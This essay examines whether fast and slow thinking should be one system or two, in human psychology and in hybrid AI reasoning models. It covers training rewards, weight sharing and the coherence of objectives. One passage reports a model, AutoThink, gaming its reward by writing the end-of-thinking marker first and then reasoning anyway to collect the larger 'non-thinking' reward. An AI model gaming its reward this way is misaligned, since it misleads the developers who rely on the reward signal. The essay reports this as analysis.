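In the standard account of the bat-and-ball problem, people who succeed think of 10 cents and then correct themselves. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) reviews experiments that test this by asking for two answers. Participants first answer under a deadline, often while remembering something unrelated, and then answer again with unlimited time. Most who are right the second time were already right the first time. De Neys also cites a large study of reasoning biases in which limiting deliberation reduced accuracy only from 62% to 52%.

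Evans and Stanovich say that intuition works well in "benign" environments, where people have practised with the relevant cues. This accounts for everyday expertise, but De Neys's evidence comes from puzzles designed to mislead, on which Evans and Stanovich expect most people to need reflection. They could reply that schooling has made the correct method automatic for some participants. That would be plausible, but it would mean that no kind of answer permanently requires the slow system.

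De Neys raises a further problem about how slow thinking starts. If people start deliberating when their intuitive answer conflicts with their deliberate one, they must already have deliberated to notice the conflict. Evans and Stanovich describe a "feeling of rightness" about the first answer, and a weak feeling could prompt more thought before any slow answer exists. However, they note that people rethink less when confident, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy. SOFAI's controller avoids the circularity De Neys describes by estimating the value of slow thinking from the slow solver's past results.

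None of this directly supports one system. In *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking* (2021), De Neys says the criticisms apply equally to single-process and dual-process theories, and doubts that evidence can decide between them. There is no agreed time limit on intuition, so when people give a correct answer quickly, a defender of two systems can always say that they deliberated a little. De Neys concludes that the dispute can't be settled at present and that settling it wouldn't matter to psychologists.

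In *Reframing Single- and Dual-Process Theories as Cognitive Models* (2021), Rumana replies that researchers can make the dispute testable by comparing models of how people allocate extra resources to a problem, which might happen all at once or gradually. In *Analytic Engagement and the Perils of Reframing the Dual- and Single-Process Models*, De Neys answers that this question would probably be just as hard to settle as the original dispute.

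### One model for both kinds of answer

Purcell, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Computational models of dual system reasoning*, compared six models of the two-answer experiments. In each model, evidence for the correct answer and evidence for the tempting wrong one build up separately, and whichever reaches a boundary first becomes the response. The simplest model used the same settings for the quick and slow answers. Others let settings change between the two, such as how fast evidence builds up or how strongly one answer inhibits the other. In the rest, the change depended on how confident the person was in the quick answer.

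A model with more adjustable settings will nearly always fit better, so the researchers used a score that penalises them, the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of adjustable settings, n is the number of observations and L is the probability that the model gives to the data. Lower is better. With 100 observations, each extra setting adds 4.6 points, so it has to raise ln L by at least 2.3 to be worth including.

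The simplest model had the best average score and was the best fit for about 70% of participants. For most people, allowing the slow process to differ from the fast one didn't improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity. A model in which confidence changed the boundary fit a minority better. Purcell and colleagues class this as a dual-system model, but a higher boundary could also describe a single process that runs longer.

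They call these results preliminary and were still checking whether their method could recover known settings from simulated data. *Computational Models of Dual-Process Reasoning* also compares six such models on bat-and-ball tasks, but its conclusion is more cautious. All six reproduced the main patterns in the data, so quite different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) asked 128 people to choose between pairs of stocks, using predictions from four experts whose past accuracy was shown. They told 67 participants to decide quickly and intuitively and the other 61 to take their time. The deliberate group took 9.2 seconds per choice and chose the better stock 91% of the time, compared with 5.6 seconds and 87% for the intuitive group. But the strategies that best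 explained participants' choices, response times and confidence did not differ significantly between the groups. For 59% of participants, the best explanation was a network in which the options and the evidence repeatedly strengthen or weaken each other until one option wins.

This is good evidence that people can think for longer without changing method. It is weaker evidence about how people calculate 17 × 24, because all the information about the stocks stayed on the screen and participants had few intermediate results to remember. Forst and Glöckner say that their results don't count against the existence of a different kind of process. Their single process also differs from Sotala's because it weighs all the evidence at once rather than in a chain of steps.

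Extra time to think often doesn't help people, which may seem to conflict with the view that slow thinking is more of the same process. Beucler and De Neys (2026), in *When fast is right and slow is wrong (rethinking intuition and deliberation)*, report that telling people to stop and think produces only small gains, and that even large payments for correct answers don't help much. In their own meta-analysis, thinking for longer did little to correct the errors of the most biased reasoners. Sotala's account can explain this, because someone who lacks the right steps, or doesn't know when to use them, can't reason well just by taking more time. For the same reason, a model won't necessarily get better answers from a longer chain of thought.

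Beucler and De Neys also describe people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although it was Noah's ark. Even under time pressure, these people were less confident in that answer than in their correct answers to ordinary questions, so they had apparently registered the problem without deliberating. Beucler and De Neys recommend improving people's intuitions as well as encouraging deliberation.

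### How slow reasoning becomes fast

People improve their intuitions largely through practice. Evans and Stanovich classify rules practised until they are automatic as Type 1, so a rule can start as Type 2 and become Type 1. AI researchers have built training methods that do something similar.

One is expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). They trained a program to play the board game Hex. A neural network quickly suggests moves, and a tree search uses its suggestions to explore how the game might continue. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so they trained the network to imitate the search. The improved network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats.

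Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The search examines them and spends 20%, 70% and 10% of its effort on them, having found that the second move is best. Training then reduces

−Σ π log p,

where π is the search's share for each move and p is the network's probability. The loss starts at 1.14 and reaches its minimum of 0.80 when the network's probabilities match the search's shares. The network will now favour the second move immediately.

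DeepMind used the same cycle in AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 Go program. The trained network alone was rated 3,055 on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, and 5,185 with search. The network had learned a great deal from search, but the program still played much better when it could search.

Both programs' method didn't transfer easily to language. In its January 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek said it had tried a similar tree search and struggled to make it work, partly because text has far more possible continuations than a board game. R1 instead learned mainly from rewards for complete attempts. DeepSeek also trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help, but this taught them to write long reasoning themselves rather than to answer quickly without it.

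In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), Yu, Xu and colleagues at Meta had a language model answer questions by various slow methods, discarded the intermediate text, and trained the model to give the final answers directly. They didn't need to know the correct answers, because they kept only examples on which the model's slow answers were consistent, for instance when most of several attempts agreed.

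The results depended on the task. When asked to join the last letters of several words, the original model got 30% right answering directly and 44.5% right when it first rephrased the question, while the distilled model got 98% right without rephrasing. The distilled model could outperform the slower method it was trained on because the filter had removed many of that method's mistakes. Distillation also worked well for ignoring misleading opinions in a question and for judging the quality of other models' answers. It failed on grade-school math problems, where the distilled model did far worse than a model that wrote out its steps.

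Despite that failure, arithmetic can become fast. In another 2024 study (*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*), Deng, Choi and Shieber removed the written steps a few at a time during training. GPT-2 Small learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers without writing any steps, with up to 99% accuracy. Standard training without steps failed beyond four-digit numbers.

Bai, Pres and colleagues later examined a network trained this way, in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025). It had learned to store products of pairs of digits in its internal values at some positions and retrieve them at later ones. The steps had moved from the text into the network, much as someone practised at arithmetic stops writing down the 240. Here the fast answer came from a compressed version of the slow procedure. Distillation doesn't guarantee that, since a model might instead learn to recognise common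 questions, and it would be hard to tell which it had learned from its answers to familiar problems.

These results favour one system to the extent that they show the boundary between fast and slow can move. But a single pass still has limits, so no amount of practice will make every long calculation fast.

### One brain, one model

Anthropic gave the best-known argument for combining the two systems in February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early hybrid model. At the time, OpenAI and DeepSeek offered their reasoning models separately from their ordinary ones. In its announcement, Anthropic noted that people use "a single brain for both quick responses and deep reflection", and concluded that reasoning should be integrated into a model rather than kept in a separate one. It added that this would be more convenient for users. In a companion post, Anthropic explained that thinking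 mode gives the same model more time, rather than switching to another model with a different strategy.

This describes the product correctly, because both modes use one set of weights. The comparison with the brain is weaker, because people have one brain whether or not that is the best arrangement, and a single brain can contain many systems. Evans and Stanovich cite the psychologist Matthew Lieberman, who argued that if one mechanism produced both kinds of thinking, conscious reasoning might simply involve more activity in the same regions. He instead found activity in different regions, and signs that each kind of processing inhibits the other.

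The brain doesn't divide neatly into two systems either. In a passage that Sotala quotes, Evans compares Type 2 systems to "ad hoc committees" that form to handle a problem and then disband, because different reasoning tasks engage different regions. The brain is therefore a good precedent for housing fast and slow thinking together, but it gives little support to the claim that a single mechanism does both.

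The human brain is a poor precedent for a single objective. Evans and Stanovich describe a study in which people chose between money now and money later. In the study, immediate rewards engaged the limbic system, a set of regions involved in emotion, while decisions about delayed rewards engaged the prefrontal cortex. Evans and Stanovich also hold that automatic processes pursue narrow goals of their own unless reflection overrides them. A person with one brain can be drawn toward a smaller payment today and still judge that waiting would be better. Fast and slow answers may likewise serve different objectives even when one model produces both.

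## The objection that separate objectives fragment a model

People don't choose to be torn between a payment today and a larger one next month. Developers do choose how to train a hybrid model, and if they reward its fast and slow answers for different things, they may give it a conflict of the same kind. The argument against doing this has five steps:

1. A hybrid model uses one set of weights for both modes.
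2. Developers who think of the modes as two systems will reward them differently.
3. Different rewards pull the shared weights in different directions.
4. The model ends up with a poor compromise between the two behaviours, or with behaviour that depends on the mode.
5. A model whose behaviour depends on the mode is inconsistent.

The two systems in a hybrid model share weights by definition, but the other steps of the objection need support. No single source seems to make the whole argument. Engineers have described the conflict between the two rewards, and decision theorists have worked out when a set of choices is inconsistent, mostly without reference to each other.

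### Lin's account of merging the modes

Junyang Lin, who worked on Alibaba's Qwen models, came closest to making the argument in the March 2026 essay *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*. Lin recalls that in early 2025 many of the Qwen team hoped to build a single model that could answer at once or think for longer, and ideally decide how much thought a question needed. Lin still considers this the right idea but says it was much easier to describe than to carry out.

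Lin says the training data is a harder problem than whether one set of weights can support both modes, which is what people tend to worry about. Companies use models that answer directly for large volumes of repetitive work such as labelling and rewriting, so developers typically reward these models for brief, quick answers in the required format. They reward a thinking model for spending more tokens on hard problems, exploring alternatives and getting the final answer right. Lin says these two profiles "pull against each other", and without carefully curated data the merged model is usually "mediocre in both directions". Its thinking becomes bloated and indecisive, while its direct answers become less crisp, less reliable and more expensive.

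Lin watched the problem arise, but the essay includes no measurements. It also supports only part of the objection. Lin never mentions System 1 or System 2, and traces the different rewards to what customers wanted from each kind of model. The bad result depends on badly curated data, so it is avoidable. Lin does complain that a poorly merged model can behave like "two awkwardly stitched personalities", but this is about what the product is like to use. Lin doesn't say that the two modes would have different values or make contradictory choices.

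### Where different rewards come from

*Thinker* (Chung, Du and Fu, 2025) cites dual-process theory as the inspiration for training a model on maths questions in four stages, each with its own reward. The model first answers within 1,000 tokens. It then has 6,000 tokens to check that answer and, if the answer was wrong, another 6,000 to find a better one. If this slower solution is correct, the model writes a short summary of it. No reward passes back to an earlier stage, so the model earns nothing in the fast stage for a wrong answer that later helps it find the right one.

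These separate rewards hardly conflict. The fast and slow stages each earn 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The checking stage is rewarded for a correct verdict. The summary has to reach the same answer as the slow solution, in steps the model might plausibly have written in the fast stage. All four rewards therefore encourage correct answers. Two small models trained this way reached average accuracies of 27.9% and 49.8%, compared with 24.9% and 45.9% after ordinary training with one reward per question. These results show that separate rewards needn't produce a poor compromise. They don't establish Chung and colleagues' conclusion that intuition and deliberation are "distinct, complementary systems", since a single network could also benefit from more specific feedback.

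BIT (2025), a company that applies behavioural science to public policy, repeats a description of the dual-process framework as "the gold standard for formulating AI system objectives". BIT goes on to describe the objective as building AI that can reason slowly as well as react quickly. That doesn't require rewarding the two for different things, so the description isn't good evidence that psychology shapes what developers reward.

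A commenter on Sotala's essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* says that the names System 1 and System 2 encourage people to confuse motives with cognitive capacities. Someone who hears that fast thinking is biased and slow thinking is rational may start to treat them as two agents with different aims, when they might differ only in what each can work out.

Developers can also arrive at different rewards without drawing on the two-systems idea from psychology. Thinking uses a lot of tokens, so one common way to train a hybrid model is to give a correct answer a larger reward if the model reached it without thinking. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 2 for a correct direct answer and 1 for a correct answer after thinking. The claim about the two-systems idea is therefore unnecessary to the objection, which depends only on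 developers sometimes rewarding the modes differently, for whatever reason.

### Two losses on one weight

A model with a single weight w shows how different rewards could do harm. Suppose training penalises its fast answers by w² and its slow answers by (w − 4)². The fast answers are best at w = 0 and the slow ones at w = 4. Training on both equally minimises

w² + (w − 4)²,

which is lowest at w = 2, where each loss is 4. At that point the gradient of the fast loss is +4 and the gradient of the slow loss is −4. The two cancel, so training stops even though neither mode is doing well.

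The compromise need not be in the middle. If 90% of the training examples are fast, the weight settles at 0.4, where the fast loss is 0.16 and the slow loss is 12.96. The two gradients also agree at some values of w. At w = 5, both losses fall as w decreases, so a model that starts there will improve in both modes until it reaches 4. After that, reducing the fast loss further increases the slow loss.

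Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Lock Expert*, extend this reasoning to a full network. They approximate each mode's loss by a quadratic curve around its best weights. If the two curves are equally steep, the extra average loss from sharing the weights is

½ × p × (1 − p) × h × d²,

where p is the share of training examples that are fast, h is the curvature of the losses and d is the distance between the two best settings. (For a network with many weights, h is a matrix and d a vector.) In the example h is 2 and d is 4, so the formula gives 4 for an even mix and 1.44 when 90% of the examples are fast. The cost is greatest when both modes are common and need very different weights.

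The simplest way to remove this loss is to give each mode its own offset. With w still at 2, fast mode subtracts 2 to get 0 and slow mode adds 2 to get 4, so both losses are zero. Wang and colleagues do something similar on a larger scale. In each layer of a transformer, they duplicate the part that processes each position separately, and a marker in the prompt determines which copy the model uses. Training on a fast answer then leaves the slow copy unchanged, and vice versa. The modes still share the rest of the network, including attention, so they can interfere with each other there.

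An ordinary hybrid model may not need separate copies, because it also reads the marker. Suppose the one-weight model gets a second weight v and an input m, which is 0 in fast mode and 1 in slow mode, and uses

w + v × m

in place of w. With w = 0 and v = 4, both losses are zero. Both modes use the same two weights, and the different rewards no longer require any compromise. In terms of the formula, a single setting is now best for both modes, so d is zero. The original example forced a compromise only because the model had no way to tell which mode it was in.

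Real hybrid models have billions of weights and a clear mode signal, so sharing weights is weak evidence of a compromise. A model still needs enough capacity to learn both behaviours, and a small model that uses weights for two styles of answer might have too few left for other things. Training can also temporarily worsen performance on one objective. If w and v both start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the first step on the combined loss raises each of them to 0.8. The fast loss rises from 0 to 0.64, although it would return to zero if training continued long enough. A developer who stopped early could therefore see real interference between two rewards that the same weights could have satisfied.

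Wang and colleagues prove that, with the rest of the network held fixed, two copies can always reach a training loss at least as low as one shared copy can. This follows because the two copies could be identical. But the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a solution, or that the model will do better on new questions. One shared copy learns from both kinds of example, which might help it generalise.

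Experiments with hybrid models have had mixed results. Wang and colleagues found that separate copies made direct answers shorter and often more accurate, which suggests that sharing had made those answers worse. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) compared a hybrid model with two specialists and found the hybrid about as good in thinking mode. Its direct answers were more accurate than the specialist's but much longer. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes starting from a weighted average of a thinking and a non-thinking model, a deliberate compromise, and then training the result on both kinds of answer.

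Different rewards can even bring the modes closer together. Gan and colleagues examined AutoThink, an earlier model whose training also gave a larger reward for correct direct answers. The training program counted an answer as direct if it began with the marker that ends the reasoning, so the model learned to earn the larger reward by writing this marker first and then reasoning anyway. On one set of competition problems, its "non-thinking" answers averaged 10,845 tokens and its thinking answers 11,976. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, similarly found that rewarding only the direct answers of Qwen3 models made those answers more like the models' thinking answers.

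At w = 2, the one-weight model behaves identically in both modes but does badly in each. With separate offsets, it does well in both, but its behaviour differs as much as possible between them. The better a model avoids a poor compromise between the modes, the more its behaviour depends on the mode, so the strength of the objection depends largely on whether such dependence is a fault.

### Paying to undo a trade

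Suppose a hybrid model manages someone's travel and holds a ticket for the morning train. In non-thinking mode, it accepts an even swap for an afternoon ticket. In thinking mode, it pays $1 to swap back. It now has the ticket it started with and a dollar less. Anyone who can switch the modes can repeat these trades, and after a hundred rounds the model will have lost $100.

No single set of values can explain these choices. The first trade implies that B is worth at least as much as A, and the second that A minus a dollar is worth more than B. If money has any value, A is also worth more than A minus a dollar. Together these give

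B ≥ A > A − $1 > B,

so B would have to be worth more than itself. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, put the rule this way: "no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences". Each mode could still be perfectly coherent on its own. The contradiction appears only when we treat the two as one agent, as the owner of the tickets presumably would.

However, a model with one goal could make the same trades. Perhaps the goal is to get its owner to a noon meeting, and in non-thinking mode the model fails to account for the afternoon train arriving too late. Paying a dollar to correct this is then sensible. The repeated losses come from making the same mistake each time, and the remedy is better fast answers or a memory of past trades.

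To tell a mistake from a difference in goals, someone could add the slow mode's conclusions to the fast mode's prompt. If the prompt says that the afternoon train misses the meeting and the fast mode then keeps the morning ticket, it probably had the right goal but too little computation. If it still swaps the ticket, the two modes seem to rank the same outcomes differently, although the fast mode might instead have failed to use the information in the prompt.

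In other cases a model should behave differently in the two modes. Suppose a medical assistant earns 1 point for a correct dose, loses 2 for a wrong one and gets 0 for referring the question to a pharmacist. In non-thinking mode it has a 60% chance of being right, so an answer is worth

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2,

and it should refer the question. In thinking mode its chance is 95%, an answer is worth 0.85, and it should give the dose. The same scoring rule leads to a referral in one mode and an answer in the other.

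Nobody could exploit this assistant as they could the travel model. Its options differ between the two modes, with a 60% chance of a correct dose in one and a 95% chance in the other, but both modes would rank those options in the same order. Behaviour that depends on the mode therefore shows inconsistency only if the modes disagree about which outcome is better when they have the same options and the same relevant information.

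### When two rewards make one objective

A developer might reply that different rewards always add up to one objective, because the training program maximises their total. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes and disputes a passage in which Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton say that a single numerical reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". The sum of the two losses in the one-weight model is a single function.

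Writing a single reward function for a model doesn't settle whether its objective is fragmented, because such a function is too easy to construct. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) observes that if a system always takes the same action in the same situation, we can define a reward of +1 for that action and −1 for every other. If the mode counts as part of the situation, this works for the travel model too. It would earn +1 for giving up the morning ticket in non-thinking mode and +1 for buying it back in thinking mode, so it would maximise its reward while losing a dollar each round.

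A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives a stricter test. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies it to AI systems with several objectives. Suppose that each objective ranks uncertain outcomes by the standard axioms of rational choice, and that the combined ranking does too. Suppose also that the combined ranking is indifferent between two options whenever every separate objective is. The combined value of an option must then be

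V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …,

and the weights must be the same in every situation.

A hybrid model can therefore think at length on some questions and answer others directly under a single objective, provided both modes weigh correctness against brevity in the same way. Say a right answer earns 1 point and every 1,000 tokens subtract 0.05. On a hard question, 4,000 tokens of thinking might raise the chance of a right answer from 60% to 95%. That adds 0.35 points on average and subtracts 0.2, so the model should think. On an easy question, the same thinking might raise the chance only from 94% to 95%, which adds 0.01, so the model should answer directly.

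Now suppose the penalty is 0.5 per 1,000 tokens in non-thinking mode and 0.05 in thinking mode. Using 1,000 more tokens to gain 20 percentage points of accuracy then lowers the model's overall score in non-thinking mode and raises it in thinking mode. This difference might still be reasonable, because people who choose the fast mode are often in a hurry, and the higher penalty would reflect how much more delay hurts them. But if developers set the penalty by mode without regard to what users need, the model has two standards for the same trade.

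Gan and colleagues' reward is a less tidy case. It is written as one function with a separate formula for each mode. After thinking, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Without thinking, a right answer earns 2, a wrong one −1 and an answer that is too long −2. (The limit is twice the average length of the final solutions that the model writes after thinking about the same question.) If p is the chance of being right without thinking and q the chance after thinking, a direct answer of acceptable length is better when

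2p − (1 − p) > q, or 3p − 1 > q.

If thinking would give the right answer 90% of the time, the model should answer directly once its chance of being right without thinking exceeds about 63%. A fixed penalty for thinking wouldn't produce these numbers, because thinking lowers the reward for a right answer by 1 but raises the reward for a wrong one by 1. Both modes still reward right answers more than wrong ones, and the model chooses between them by comparing rewards on a single scale, so it is reasonable to call this one objective that scores mistakes in an unusual way.

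Fixed weights are not always enough. Pitis gives the example of an agent that values both work and play but discounts them at different rates. Play is worth 0.5 a day and loses half its value with each day of delay, while work is worth 0.3 a day and loses only a tenth. Adding the two gives these totals:

| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
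| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it puts work off again and ends up playing every day, the worst plan in the table. Pitis proves that if objectives may discount the future at different rates, no method of combining them can satisfy Harsanyi's conditions and also make today's preferences agree with tomorrow's. A reward that also depends on the past can prevent this, for example by no longer rewarding play after the agent has taken a day off. Developers could create a similar problem if they rewarded fast answers for pleasing the user now and slow answers for the outcome of a project months later.

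Some goals may also be impossible to weigh against each other. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that putting goals into a single numerical reward assumes that they are comparable. That assumption is harmless for correctness and the price of tokens, but more doubtful for values such as justice and mercy. Bowling and colleagues mention these two as a possible case in which a person has no preference at all, which differs from valuing both equally.

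### People with two selves

Economists have long explained procrastination and similar failures by dividing a person in two. In 1981, Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin modelled a person as a farsighted planner and a short-sighted doer with different preferences. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), in its background paper for Thaler's Nobel prize, says the model describes people who can work out the best plan but fail to follow it. The model helps explain why people put money into savings schemes that stop them from spending it. Shefrin (2025) calls it the first formal economic model of a two-system approach to individual decisions and links the doer and planner to Kahneman's two systems.

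The second well-known model, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine published in 2006, has a patient long-run self and a short-sighted short-run self. According to the glossary entry *dual self model*, it covers attitudes to risk as well as self-control. The short-run self always does what is best for the moment, but the long-run self can restrain it through unpleasant effort. Suppose a slice of cake brings 5 units of pleasure now and 8 units of regret later, so eating it is worth −3 overall. The long-run self should resist if the effort is worth −2, but give in if the person is tired and the effort is worth −4.

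Fudenberg and Levine's model has two selves, but it makes the same predictions as a model of one optimiser who loses utility by exercising self-control. It could equally well describe a single self with two interacting subsystems. It shows that conflict inside a decision-maker can be compatible with a single objective for the whole. Thaler and Shefrin's model is a better precedent for the objection, because its planner and doer have separate preferences.

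Stanovich thinks fast and slow thinking can conflict in people even when both use the relevant facts. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), he argues that many automatic responses evolved because they helped our genes spread, which is not always good for us. A craving for sugar was useful when food was scarce but can harm someone who has plenty. Deliberate thought is more closely tied to a person's own goals and can override the craving. Evolution and upbringing shaped the two kinds of thinking over different periods and by different standards, much as developers might train two modes with different rewards.

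The brain-imaging evidence for this kind of division is disputed. Evans and Stanovich cite a 2004 study by Samuel McClure and colleagues, in which people chose between money now and money later. The researchers found that limbic regions responded to immediate rewards, while parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the delay. People tended to choose the later reward when those prefrontal and parietal regions were relatively more active. The researchers concluded that separate systems value immediate and delayed rewards.

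Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher challenged this in 2007. They asked people to choose between $20 now and a larger sum later, and used the choices to estimate how much each person valued delayed money. A common formula for this is

V = A / (1 + kD),

where A is the amount, D is the delay and k measures impatience. For someone with k = 0.01 per day, $40 in 100 days is worth $20 now. Kable and Glimcher found that activity in several of the regions that McClure and colleagues had linked to immediate rewards rose and fell with the value of the delayed sum. These regions can't be concerned only with immediate rewards. They may have responded more strongly to immediate rewards in the earlier study because people usually value such rewards more.

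Even if Kable and Glimcher are right that the brain compares immediate and delayed rewards on a common scale, people can still choose inconsistently. Someone with k = 0.1 per day values $20 now at $20 and $30 in ten days at $15, so takes the $20. If both payments are delayed by another 30 days, they are worth $5 and $6, and the same person prefers to wait for the $30. After those 30 days, that person will want to switch to the $20. One system with one valuation formula thus produces the reversal that the planner and doer were meant to explain, so inconsistent choices are weak evidence of two objectives, in people or in models.

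### Two opposite remedies

Someone who accepts the objection can give both modes the same objective or give each mode its own model. With either change, separate rewards no longer train the same weights, but the two changes solve different problems.

A shared objective addresses the conflict over the train tickets. If developers reward both modes for getting the traveller to the meeting and penalise delay equally in both, the modes should rank the tickets alike, apart from mistakes. They could still behave differently, since one objective can favour a quick answer to one question and a long one to another. *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories* (2021) goes further and argues that having two systems might itself be a rational trade-off. But even with a shared objective, the model has to learn to write short answers after one marker and long reasoning after another, and training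 for one style could damage the other.

Using two separate models avoids the poor compromise. In the one-weight example, the fast model can settle at 0 and the slow one at 4, and neither has any loss. Alibaba switched to separate models in July 2025, which Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, described as a reversal of its hybrid release in April. Lin says that separation let teams work on each mode's problems more cleanly. However, the two models' goals can still conflict. A travel service that sent quick requests to one model and difficult ones to the other could swap the morning ticket for the afternoon one and then pay to get it back.

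The remedies are compatible, and SOFAI combines them, using separate fast and slow solvers and a controller that evaluates both by one measure of reward. Lin would prefer to keep a single model but replace the switch between two modes with a smooth range of effort, ideally letting the model choose its own level. That would remove the sharp boundary at which a developer might change the reward, but the penalty for thinking could still vary along the range, and the model would be consistent only if the penalty varied for good reasons.

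## How one objective can produce two systems

A hybrid model that weighs accuracy against tokens in the same way in both modes has a single objective, even if it thinks about some questions and answers others at once. Suppose it gains from accuracy and pays a small price for every token:

score = chance of a right answer − 0.00002 × number of tokens.

The model can give a fast answer of 200 tokens or a slow one of 4,000. On a hard problem, the fast answer is right 70% of the time and the slow one 95%. On an easy problem, the figures are 98% and 99%.

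| | Fast answer | Slow answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problem | 0.70 − 0.004 = 0.696 | 0.95 − 0.08 = 0.870 |
| Easy problem | 0.98 − 0.004 = 0.976 | 0.99 − 0.08 = 0.910 |

The model does best by thinking about the hard problem and answering the easy one directly.

Whether the model should use both fast and slow answers depends on the penalty per token. The slow answer takes 3,800 extra tokens. It gains 0.25 on the hard problem, so it is worthwhile there if the penalty is below about 0.000066. On the easy problem it gains only 0.01, so the penalty must be below about 0.0000026. Between these two values, the model should think only on the hard problem. With a lower penalty it should always think, and with a higher one it never should. The same form of objective can therefore favor one way of answering or two, so we can't infer the number of objectives from the number of systems.

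The example assumes that the model has exactly two ways to answer, without explaining why a mind or a model would have two rather than one or twenty.

### How many systems are worth having

Ideally, an agent would work out the best amount of thought for each problem, but that calculation can take more effort than it saves. Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, consider an agent that instead chooses from a small set of systems, each of which does a different amount of computation. A larger set is more likely to include a system that suits the problem, but it makes choosing harder. In simplified form, the best set is the one that maximises

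average score of the best system for each problem − cost of choosing among the systems.

Suppose half the questions in the opening example are hard and half are easy. Fast answers to everything would average 0.836, slow answers 0.890, and the right choice each time 0.923. Choosing correctly therefore gains 0.033 over always thinking, which equals the penalty for 1,650 tokens. If the model needs more tokens than that to tell which kind of question it faces, it should always think. Treating a hard question as easy loses 0.174, and treating an easy one as hard loses 0.066. Even if choosing used no tokens, a model that misjudged more than 27.5% of each kind would do better to think about everything.

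The value of having both options also depends on how many questions are easy. If nine in ten are, the best single policy is to answer fast, and adding the slow option is worth only 870 tokens per question. It is worth nothing if all the questions are easy.

Milli and colleagues studied an agent making a single choice between two alternatives and an agent planning a series of actions whose results depend partly on chance (a Markov decision process). They found that the best number of systems depends on how varied the environment is and how much effort it takes to choose among systems. When two systems were best, one was fast but made more mistakes, and the other was slow but accurate.

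In *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) ask why people would have two systems rather than "one or 93". They find a plausible range of conditions in which the best pair is a system that doesn't deliberate and one that gains accuracy by deliberating. They also argue that extra systems have drawbacks however the agent chooses among them. For example, an agent that learns by trial and error which system to use will take longer to learn if it has more of them, and will make harmful mistakes along the way.

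Lin's proposal to replace the two modes of a hybrid model with a smooth range of effort would give the model more levels to learn about. This counts against the proposal, but not decisively. Neighbouring levels probably give similar results, so picking a slightly wrong level would do little harm, and what the model learned about one level would help it judge the next.

Milli and colleagues conclude that people who are inconsistent when they switch between System 1 and System 2 aren't necessarily irrational, because the inconsistency may come from using limited resources sensibly. The same could be true of a hybrid model whose answers depend on its mode. But the analysis assumes that both systems serve the same goal, so we can't use it to determine whether a particular model's modes do.

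It is also a weak argument for two mechanisms, because the fast and slow systems might run the same procedure for different lengths of time. For example, finding a square root by repeated averaging gives a rough answer after a step or two and a more accurate one after several more.

### A simple rule and its exceptions

A second theory does involve two mechanisms. It starts from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best model M of some data D is the one that minimises

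L(M) + L(D|M),

where L(M) is the length of the model's description and L(D|M) is the length of whatever else one needs to reconstruct the data. For example, "she cycles to work, except on 3 March and 9 June" describes a year of commuting more briefly than a list of every journey. The rule is the model, and the exceptions are the rest.

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, apply this to behaviour. Their agent has two policies, each of which gives a probability for every available action. The default policy, π₀, is the rule. The control policy, π, decides what the agent actually does, exceptions included. Training maximises

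E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)].

The first term, E[R], is the agent's expected reward from following the control policy. L(π₀) is the complexity of the default policy, and L(π|π₀) measures how far the control policy departs from it. λ sets how much weight simplicity gets relative to reward.

Two neural networks of the same size produce the two policies from the same inputs. Random noise in the default network's weights limits how much information they can hold, which pushes the network toward simple rules. The control network has no such noise, and its output overrides the default network's.

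Moskovitz and colleagues tested this agent on the Stroop task, in which people see the name of a colour in coloured ink and must either read the word or name the ink. Most people find it hard to say "blue" when the word "red" appears in blue ink. In the simulation, 80% of trials asked for the word and 20% for the ink, and the word and ink conflicted on half of each kind. Always going by the word would give the right response on all the reading trials and half the ink trials, or 90% overall. Always going by the ink would be right on only 60%. The default network learned to respond to the word and ignore both the ink and the instruction, while the control network learned to follow the instruction.

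If the control network puts all its probability on one response, the penalty for an exception is −ln p, where p is the probability that the default network gave to that response. Suppose the default network gives the word a probability of 90% and the other response 10%. The penalty is then 0.11 when the word is the right response and 2.30 when it isn't. Moskovitz and colleagues multiplied this penalty by 0.1, which makes it 0.01 or 0.23. A correct response earns a reward of 1, so overriding the default is worthwhile despite the penalty.

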